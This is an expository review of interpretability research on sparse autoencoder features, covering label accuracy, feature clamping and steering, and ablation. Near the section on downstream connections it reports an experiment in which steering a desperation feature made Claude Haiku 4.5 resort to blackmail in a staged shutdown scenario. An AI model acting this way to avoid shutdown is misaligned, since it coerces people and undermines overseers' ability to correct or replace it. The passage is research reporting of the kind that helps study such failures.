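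The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared some of them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than the quality of the texts.

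Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, but sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption. The averages may overstate sensitivity in large dictionaries, because the researchers excluded features that were rare or needed more context than a short excerpt provides. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionaries.

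These figures are much higher than Anthropic's because the two tests measure different things. Tian and colleagues tested features on texts that resemble each feature's own examples, while the Anthropic team used texts that match the feature's name. Someone who used the brain sciences feature to flag texts about neuroscience would miss most of them, even if the feature perfectly detected the narrower subject it represents.

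### How accurate are automated labels?

The feature names in the Anthropic studies received close human attention, but most features have only a label written by a language model, and some of these labels are plainly wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined labelled features of Llama 3.1 8B. For one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", they wrote sentences to match each level of the 0 to 3 rubric, and the feature's activation rose with each level. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee", because it detects the word fragment "coff". A third, whose label describes exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. The last two features respond consistently to wording rather than to the concept in the label.

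Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, but texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded specifically to the word "Hates" in film titles.

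Researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such mistakes are. Measuring that requires scores for many labels. In a detection test, a judge model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active in each new passage. In SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the score is the share of passages the judge gets right, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). A simulation test is harder because the judge must predict the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

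van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran both tests on a small model, Pythia-160M, with four collections of text. Average detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.69 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and average simulation scores were between 0.57 and 0.71. The averages conceal how unstable the scores of individual features are. When the researchers drew new passages at random from the same collection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Lasting differences between features accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores across draws. A high score for a single feature therefore means little until someone repeats the test with new passages.

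Feature labels for larger models are of similar quality. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested labels that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for 512 features of Qwen3.6-27B, using passages of ordinary text. Given only a label, a judge said it fitted 71 per cent of the new passages that activated the feature.

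The team also had labels written from artificial texts, generated by a language model trained to activate a given direction as strongly as possible. With these labels, the judge recognised only 38 per cent of the activating passages, although it made fewer false identifications. This result fits the objection about extreme examples. The researchers instead attributed it to the artificial texts being too similar to one another, but choosing more varied ones did not close the gap.

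A test's design can also produce a high score unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing, a variant of detection in which the software marks certain tokens and the judge decides whether they fit the label. In 1,001 stored tests of features from GPT-2 small, the judges' average accuracy was 0.838, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marks reached 0.969. The rule works because the software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in the others. It has to know in advance how many marks the non-activating passages contain, but a version without this knowledge still reached 0.905. Chen found no sign that the judges were counting marks, and they may have used the labels, but the score alone cannot prove that they did.

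Simulation has a similar weakness when the excerpts are centred on the strongest token. On the stored excerpts, always predicting activity on the middle token gave a correlation of 0.732 without any label. Chen therefore cut ordinary passages at random points and tested 49 features with a commercial model as judge. The correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels clearly contained information about the features, but predictions based on them accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activation strength. A better judge might predict more accurately from the same labels. Chen did not find that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong, but recommends reporting every score next to the best score possible without the label. Other researchers have found that even SAEs trained on random networks score close to ordinary ones.

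### Does the meaning depend on the texts searched?

Every method that starts from a feature's strongest examples depends on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs were used on language models. They searched for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

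Each set of sentences would have supported a different confident label. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found patterns in 80 per cent of cases for neurons and 82 per cent for random directions, but in only 14 per cent for randomly chosen sentences. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

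This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and so tend to share a theme. Searching a different collection turns up a different cluster, whose sentences share a different theme.

This experiment did not involve SAE features, which are active on far fewer inputs than a random direction. But the labels of SAE features still depend on which texts are searched. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared their artificial texts with the strongest examples from a search of 10 million tokens. For about 30 per cent of features, an artificial text activated the feature more strongly than anything in the search.

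The choice of texts matters most when the goal is to understand a model in unfamiliar situations. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about recent work on neurons. It proposes testing interpretations on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards.

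## What happens when a feature is clamped?

Clamping tests whether a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests. A researcher fixes the feature at a chosen strength, whatever the input, while the model generates text.

### The procedure

Templeton and colleagues clamped features of Claude 3 Sonnet in five steps:

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE covers, which gives the activations x.
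2. Pass x through the SAE to get the feature strengths and the reconstruction x̂, and keep the leftover error, x − x̂.
3. Replace one feature's current strength f with a target strength t, leave the other strengths alone, and rebuild the reconstruction.
4. Add the error back.
5. Put the result in the place of x and run the remaining layers as usual.

They did this at every token position, in the user's message as well as in the model's reply.

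The fourth step matters because the Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. If the researchers dropped this error, the output would change even when they clamped a feature to its current strength, and they could not separate the feature's effect from the SAE's inaccuracy.

The five steps reduce to a short formula. Changing the strength from f to t changes the reconstruction by (t − f)d, where d is the feature direction, scaled to length 1. Adding the error then cancels everything else the SAE did:

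new x = x̂ + (t − f)d + (x − x̂) = x + (t − f)d

For clamping, the SAE supplies only the direction d and the current strength f. If f is 3 and the target is 5, clamping adds 2d. The target can also be negative, although the encoder never produces a negative strength. If f is 0 and the target is −5, clamping subtracts 5d. Researchers usually interpret this as suppressing the concept, but the texts that activate a feature provide no direct evidence of what the opposite direction means.

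Clamping one feature can also change the readings of others. In the earlier clock-face example, an input consisting only of d₂ at strength 1 becomes 3d₁ + d₂ when the first feature is clamped to 3. An SAE applied to these new activations gives 2.5 for the first feature and zero for the second, even though only the first was clamped. The later layers of a language model also read activations by dot products, so the same interference affects them on a smaller scale.

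### Clamping, adding, multiplying and ablating

Papers use the word "steering" for several operations that differ in how they treat a token's existing feature strength.

| Operation | Vector added | Where f = 0 | Where f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping to 5 | (5 − f)d | 5d | −3d |
| Adding 5 | 5d | 5d | 5d |
| Multiplying by 5 | 4f × d | nothing | 32d |
| Ablating to zero | −f × d | nothing | −8d |

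Clamping a feature to a value has the same effect as adding that value wherever the feature is inactive. Where the feature is already strong, clamping can weaken it even when the aim is to strengthen it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) added a constant for this reason. Multiplying the feature's activation has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it could not make a model mention a bridge in a conversation about tax.

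Ablation also comes in several forms. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) sets a feature either to zero or to its average on the task, and keeps the SAE's error term in both cases. Directional ablation, which *AbsTopK* (2025) describes for steering vectors, removes an activation's entire component along a direction, regardless of which features contributed to it. On the clock face, the input 2d₂ has a first-feature strength of 0, so setting that feature to zero changes nothing. But its dot product with d₁ is −1, so directional ablation along d₁ adds d₁ to cancel that component.

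### The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues expressed strengths as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varied by feature.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic later let the public try this effect as Golden Gate Claude. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have. Both results show that clamping a feature can bring its concept into the output. The team had named the features only from the texts that activate them, and then clamped them on prompts where they were inactive, so the method did not guarantee that the effects would match the names.

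The researchers tested the code-error feature more demandingly, clamping it to both positive and negative values. They first gave Sonnet a correct Python session that defines an addition function and calls it on 1 and 2. With the feature at 3 times its maximum, the model continued the session with an invented error message saying that Python cannot add two integers. They then used the version with the misspelled variable "rihgt", for which the model normally predicts an error message. With the feature at −5 times its maximum, it predicted 3, the result the program would give without the bug. When the prompt ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model instead rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, although this effect depended on the details of the prompt.

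With the feature clamped to a negative value, the model reads a broken program and gives the result that the working version would produce. General damage to the model could perhaps explain a false error message, but it is a poor explanation for this correct result. The negative clamp is therefore good evidence that later layers use the feature's direction to distinguish faulty code from working code.

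The addition feature is active on the names of functions that add. For example, it is active on a function called "bar" if "bar" computes a sum or calls another function that does, but not if "bar" multiplies. The team asked Sonnet for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally answers 2. With the addition feature clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet stayed on topic but answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

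There is some evidence that Sonnet also uses the addition feature when nobody intervenes. On a prompt that actually required running an addition function, the feature had one of the ten strongest attributions, which are estimates of how much each feature contributed to an output. This bears on the fourth claim set out earlier, that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. Clamping alone can't establish that claim.

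For all of these examples, the team picked features with clear meanings and adjusted the strength for each one. The experiments show that some features have effects that match their names, but they don't show what share of the millions of features would.

### Why does strong steering damage the text?

An example with invented numbers shows how large these interventions are. Suppose the activations at some token form an arrow of length 64, and a feature with a maximum strength of 8 is inactive there. A length of 64 would be typical in a model with 4,096 dimensions under Anthropic's scaling, which makes the average squared length equal to the number of dimensions. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum adds an arrow of length 80, which is longer than the original one.

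By Pythagoras, the new arrow has a length of √(64² + 80²), or about 102. Later layers rescale the stream to a standard length before they process it. Rescaling the new arrow back to 64 shrinks all the original content to 62 per cent of its former size.

| Clamped to | Length added | New length | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | 8 | 64.5 | 99% |
| 5 × maximum | 40 | 75.5 | 85% |
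| 10 × maximum | 80 | 102.4 | 62% |
| 100 × maximum | 800 | 802.6 | 8% |

The original content includes the grammar of the sentence, the user's question and whatever the model has already written. As this content shrinks, the model has less information for choosing the next word. Templeton and colleagues found that Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly, when a feature was clamped to around 100 times its maximum activation.

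*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that as the strength of a steering vector added at every position of a transformer keeps increasing, the next-token probabilities converge to values that depend only on the vector, not the prompt. This accounts for the repetition, since the model keeps drawing from the same short list of words whatever text came before. With very strong steering towards joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

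They also analysed weak steering, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Near zero, the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the steering strength, so very weak steering barely raises the loss, and doubling a small strength quadruples the increase. At high strengths the loss levels off because the output no longer depends on the input. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same U-shape around zero and levelling off at high strengths. The vectors in these experiments were differences between average activations on two sets of texts, not SAE features, but the argument about rescaling applies to any added vector.

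The theory also explains why there is often a usable range of intermediate strengths. As the strength rises, most words related to the target concept become more likely, then less likely as a few dominant words crowd them out. The probability of unrelated words peaks at a lower strength. In this range, the concept is therefore prominent and the model can still produce a variety of words.

### What does an effect at 10 times the maximum say about ordinary use?

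In the invented example, the value that a later layer reads along the feature direction is at most about 8 on ordinary text, but 50 under the clamp, even after rescaling. Suppose a later neuron fires only when this value exceeds 20. The clamp makes the neuron fire, which the feature never does in ordinary use. If the change in the output depends on that neuron, the experiment has revealed a connection that the model doesn't normally use. The clamp also holds the feature at this level on every token, including commas and the user's own words, whereas most features are normally active on only a few tokens.

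Templeton and colleagues noted that interesting results typically required clamping a feature to strengths outside the range they had observed. They suspected that this was because ordinary text activates several related features together, while the experiment raises only one. The extra strength would then compensate for the absence of the others. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result is evidence about a group of features and not about the one named in the experiment.

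If clamping a feature at extreme strength produces a behaviour, the later layers can turn the feature's direction into that behaviour. Testing whether they normally do so requires experiments at ordinary strengths, such as ablation.

### How do the effects change with strength?

A dose-response curve shows how the output changes as the steering strength increases, which gives far more information than a single striking example. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, drew such curves from 1.4 million responses by three small models, steered towards 150 concepts. A language model sorted the responses into those that missed the concept, those that expressed it coherently, and those that were incoherent. As the strength rose, the first group shrank and the third grew, so the success rate, meaning the share of responses in the second group, rose and then fell. Averaged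 over all the strengths tested, the success rate was between 11 and 23 per cent, depending on the model and on how the researchers had made the steering vector. The best strength and the width of the usable range differed greatly between concepts, and for some concepts the responses went from showing no effect to being incoherent within a narrow range of strengths.

Those experiments used steering vectors made from labelled examples, but SAE features follow a similar pattern. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question and found that the output matched the target type better as strength increased, but became less fluent at high strengths.

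McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical subjects while boosting an unrelated SAE feature. Weak boosts had little effect, and strong ones made the text incoherent. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes broke off and started again while the boost was still on. In one case, they boosted a feature for body positions and asked about calculating probability. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

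Such recoveries occurred in 3.8 per cent of steered responses from this model and in less than 1 per cent from four smaller ones. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The model need not have detected the intervention, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself, and more often. Even so, a clamp doesn't fully determine the output. The model generates each token based on the text so far, including its own steered text, and later tokens can partly undo the effect.

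In the same experiments, no single boost strength worked well for every feature. When the researchers set the boost separately for each feature, 7.4 per cent of responses contained a restart. With a uniform boost, at most 2.7 per cent did, because some features had too little effect and others produced gibberish.

### Anthropic's study of social bias

A few months after the Sonnet paper, Anthropic tested whether such steering was useful in practice. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports experiments on 29 Sonnet features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. To measure how much steering damaged the model's general abilities, the researchers used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research.

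Accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that range. The range was roughly the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The study refers to the Sonnet paper for the details of its method, so its steering factors may also be multiples of each feature's maximum activation. If so, the Golden Gate experiment, which used a factor of 10, was well outside the range in which the model kept its abilities.

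*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how clamping a feature changed Sonnet's response when it was asked to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing as a female profession. At 12, it ignored the request and wrote a confused passage about women in elementary teaching.

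Within the usable range, many effects were large and in the expected direction. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 per cent. But the side effects could be as large as the intended ones:

- The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score on BBQ, a test of whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes, by 10 per cent. It raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age bias.
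- The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9 per cent.

The first result also shows that a label can name the right subject without indicating the direction of the effect. The label only means that the feature is active on discussions of gender bias, though a reader might expect more "awareness" of the bias to reduce it. Raising the feature may have just made the model bring up gender more often.

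Two features had more useful effects. Raising either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. Setting the multiple perspectives feature to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the test. Raising the neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly.

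The study covered 29 of millions of features and used multiple-choice questions, with only ten sampled answers to each. Steering also affected how the model processed the question, so an answer might have changed because the model interpreted the question differently. The researchers concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. They suggested that multiplying features that are already active might work better, because adding a constant may create internal states that are meaningless to the model.

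### The steering-grid study

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether a steered model still writes well. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined the writing. They argued that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength, which tests only one cell of a larger grid. Their grid varies the strength and compares steering with one feature, with several features together, and with a random direction.

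One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers added multiples of the feature's direction to the activations at one layer while asking the model questions about its own nature, and collected 96 responses at each strength. For comparison, activations at that layer had an average length of about 1,577 on six other prompts, three introspective questions and three practical requests, such as one for a recipe.

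| Strength | Responses with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken text |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% |

Both raising and lowering the feature made disclaimers rarer. If the label described what the feature does, raising it should have kept them frequent. At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher reflecting on thought and self-examination. Anyone who had tested only negative strengths would have concluded that the label was correct.

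The last column of the table is misleading because the standard check detects only very short outputs and immediate repetition of words or characters. The researchers also measured word diversity, the number of different words divided by the total. At +500 it was 46 per cent of its unsteered level, and only 12 of the 96 responses passed a stricter test for varied text without repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering did change the model's voice, but most of the philosophical answers repeated the same phrases, and only a minority of responses were fully coherent.

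The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where pushing a similar disclaimer feature to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent of responses and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6 to 100 per cent. Word diversity stayed at 98 per cent of normal. The feature's label described only one of its two coherent effects. A Qwen feature for humans creating art behaved more simply. Raising it increased the model's use of philosophical vocabulary almost steadily, with a slight drop at the highest strength. Another feature's effect also appeared to reverse at high strength, but only because the text had broken down into loops and jumbled words. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features for further reversals and found none that held up, but Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths needed to see one, so it is unknown how common reversals are.

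Steering in random directions tests whether the size of a push alone explains the damage. At −1,000, steering a single Qwen feature made the activations 1.57 times as long on average, and their cosine with the original was 0.64 (1 would mean an unchanged direction). These figures are close to the 1.60 and 0.62 in the invented example at 10 times the maximum. Random pushes of the same size reduced word diversity to 65 per cent of normal, the same as the single feature did. The model still generally kept to its task, and most of its recipes still looked like recipes.

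Suppressing three related features together did a different kind of damage, with nearly the same overall distortion. Some instructions for making soup or changing a tyre kept their layout, but meaningless codes replaced the ingredients and steps. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features never produced them, although it damaged the text in other ways.

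The contrast was sharper on Llama-3.1-8B. In recipes and other practical instructions, adding random vectors left word diversity at 90 per cent of normal, while suppressing a single feature with a vector of the same length cut it to 27 per cent. The damage therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. This supports the view that feature directions have a special role in the model, but it also means that steering along them can do more harm than adding a random vector of the same length.

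The best example of steering without such harm also came from Llama. At a moderate positive strength, the same feature, whose label concerns descriptions of what AI can do, put its typical vocabulary into 50 to 80 per cent of the practical instructions. Word diversity was slightly above normal, and 83 per cent of the responses passed the stricter test.

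## Why do some features change behaviour and others not?

A feature affects the output only through the later calculations that use it. Two features can therefore be active on the same word and have the same label but quite different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example from Anthropic's models. They asked "What is the color of grass?", requested a one-word answer, and found two cross-layer transcoder features active on the same token of the prompt. Both are in the middle layers and activate most strongly on similar texts, mostly code that mentions green. The words they promote most directly are nearly all words for green.

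Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing Feature A left the answer as it was.

Features A and B affect behaviour differently because they connect to different later features. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Some of these predict the next digits of a code, and others detect the syntax for setting a colour. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green". If this explanation is right, suppressing Feature A should affect the output when the model is prompted for a hex code. When prompted for the hex value of green, the model normally outputs 00FF00, but with Feature A suppressed it output 0000FF, the code for blue.

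A researcher who had tried only the grass question would have concluded that Feature A accompanies the concept but doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Steering that has no effect on the prompts tested may still have an effect on others.

### Ranking a feature by what it feeds

The direct connection between two transcoder features is called a virtual weight. It is the dot product e · d, where e is the later feature's encoder weights and d is the earlier feature's direction. In a cross-layer transcoder, d is the sum of the directions that the earlier feature writes in the layers between the two. Virtual weights alone are a poor guide to which features affect each other, because millions of features share the residual stream and nearly all of them overlap a little. Two features can have a large virtual weight that has no effect because they are never active together.

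Goel and colleagues therefore rank connections by TWERA, short for target-weighted expected residual attribution:

TWERA = (e · d) × (average of f × g) / (average of g)

Here f is the strength of the earlier feature and g the strength of the later one, and the averages run over a large sample of text. The fraction is the earlier feature's average strength, weighted by the later feature's strength on each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say green" feature is active on two tokens, at strengths 1 and 3, and the earlier feature has strengths 0 and 4 there. The fraction is (0 + 12) / (1 + 3) = 3, so a virtual weight of 0.5 gives a TWERA of 1.5. A frisbee feature with a virtual weight of 2 has a TWERA of zero if it is never active on the same tokens as the earlier feature.

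The TWERA correction can rank a pair of features high despite a tiny virtual weight, simply because the two are often active together. It also tends to leave inhibitory connections out of the list, since a feature that switches another one off will seldom be active alongside it. TWERA ignores connections that run through attention layers.

To test whether the ranking helps, the team collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score is the correct feature's normalised rank, (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. The last column below converts each score into an average position in a group of five.

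| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Position out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

The examples from which most feature labels are written were thus barely better than guessing on these groups. The groups were chosen to be hard, with members that look alike, so examples may be more informative about an ordinary feature. Downstream features improved the ranking only modestly, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

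One prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire. Three features seemed to concern blue, but their downstream connections suggested that one was about colours in general, one about the red-green-blue triple used in computing, and one about naming the colour blue. Only suppressing the third feature changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

The team also applied the method to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these features in only one scenario, a staged dilemma in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Adding one desperation feature made it resort to blackmail, but adding the others had no effect. Only the effective feature had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the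 others fed into features for discussing it.

### Features that detect and features that promote

At every position, a language model has to register the current word and predict the next one, and these tasks call for different features. A feature that detects the word "contact" may be useful because it makes "lenses" more likely to come next. If so, boosting it will make the model produce text about lenses.

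Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a feature's input and output roles. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the tokens it would promote if no later layer intervened, and kept the top 20. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly boosted the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the gain in probability of the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions, adjusted for its rank.

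Of 6,800 features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in between scored low on both. A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Boosting it moderately had no recognisable effect, and boosting it hard made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

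The output score predicted which features were useful for steering. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens without feature selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only features scoring at least 0.9. Selecting features only by whether they came from later layers gave about 0.8, so depth doesn't explain the whole gain. Part of the gain is to be expected, however, because the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens.

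A more independent test came from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a steered response expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's figure of a nearly threefold improvement is relative to the lower scores that AxBench's creators had reported for SAEs. Relative to the paper's own unfiltered results, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filter identifies features that steer well, but it also discards the concepts attached to the rejected features, so it doesn't supply a feature for every concept.

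This method works best for features that act on the output directly. The token list alone would not distinguish the two "green" features, since both lists consist of words for green and the features' effects depend on what the middle layers pass on.

A feature's statistical association with an answer is no better a guide to its effect on behaviour than a list of the texts that activate it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by association barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, which means that feature had been suppressing the correct answer.

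The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their larger comparison is consistent with it. They predicted the effects of ablations from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the activations are nudged in a given direction. In four models, gradients gave the correct sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for linear probes. Some of the probes' failures occurred because they read only the last token, so they predicted no change for features active earlier in the prompt, which the study counted as an error. Gradients describe only small changes, and for most features the estimate was off by more than half when the steering reached five times the feature's maximum activation.

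Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found the same split when building a single feature for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender. Across 15 tasks and ten models, directions computed from activations detected the concept best, while those computed from gradients were best at changing the output.

### Duplicates, backups and counterweights

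A feature can fail to change the output because other parts of the model carry the same information. In the simplest case, two features always have the same strength, but later layers use only one of them. The other predicts the output equally well, but steering it has no effect. If later layers use both, steering either one changes the output, but ablating one leaves the same information available through the other.

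*Many Are My Names* (2026) does not rely on ablation, partly because, in a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers knew was tied to it. An SAE may split one representation into several features. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, in which case removing it at one token leaves it available at the others.

A feature can measurably affect a model's scores without changing its answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features for personal names in GPT-2, using sentences that the model had to complete with the correct one of two names. The model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by 3.71 on average. Ablating a name's feature reduced this margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. A loss of that size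 usually leaves the right name well ahead. Even when the researchers ablated fifteen such features together, the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts.

Other groups of features are indispensable. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that assign an arbitrary label to each set of trigger words, then asked which label matched a new list. They found nine features that were active on nearly all such prompts. Ablating all nine cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Testing features together can therefore reveal a role that single ablations miss. Considering features together can also help with steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that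 simply taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice, and that including similar, split features could improve steering.

Later parts of the model can also compensate for a change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of the model Chinchilla 7B during factual recall, another attention layer had a larger effect than before. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair across several model families and sizes after removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect.

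The rescaling before the model computes its output can partly offset the effect of ablating a feature. Suppose the residual stream consists of two perpendicular parts of lengths 6 and 8, so its total length is 10. If an ablation removes the first part, the remaining length is 8, and rescaling to 10 makes the second part 25 per cent stronger. Any evidence for the same answer in that part now counts for more, although no component has responded to the ablation.

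Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally erase part of what a head writes, and erase less when the head is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the undamaged model. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of an answer, and a later component always subtracts a quarter of whatever the head adds. The head's net contribution is 3. Removing the head removes both the 4 and the subtraction of 1, so the score falls by only 3. An observer who expected a fall of 4 would think the later component had compensated for the damage, when it had only followed its usual rule. In a name-completion task, all seven of the attention heads that fitted this account offset part of an earlier contribution in this way.

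These experiments removed attention heads or layers, not SAE features. But rescaling affects any change to the residual stream, and a component that counteracts a feature would reduce its effect in the same way. So a small effect from ablating a feature is weak evidence that the intact model makes little use of it.

### How should a label describe an effect?

Some features have different effects in different contexts, so a label can't name a single effect. Hoang and colleagues ablated individual features in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Of 10,632 features connected with the country a city is in, only 25 changed the scores in a consistent direction. Labels that name an output word were even less suitable for features that perform operations such as copying. A feature that helps to copy a word from earlier in the prompt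 should be labelled with that operation, because it has to favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

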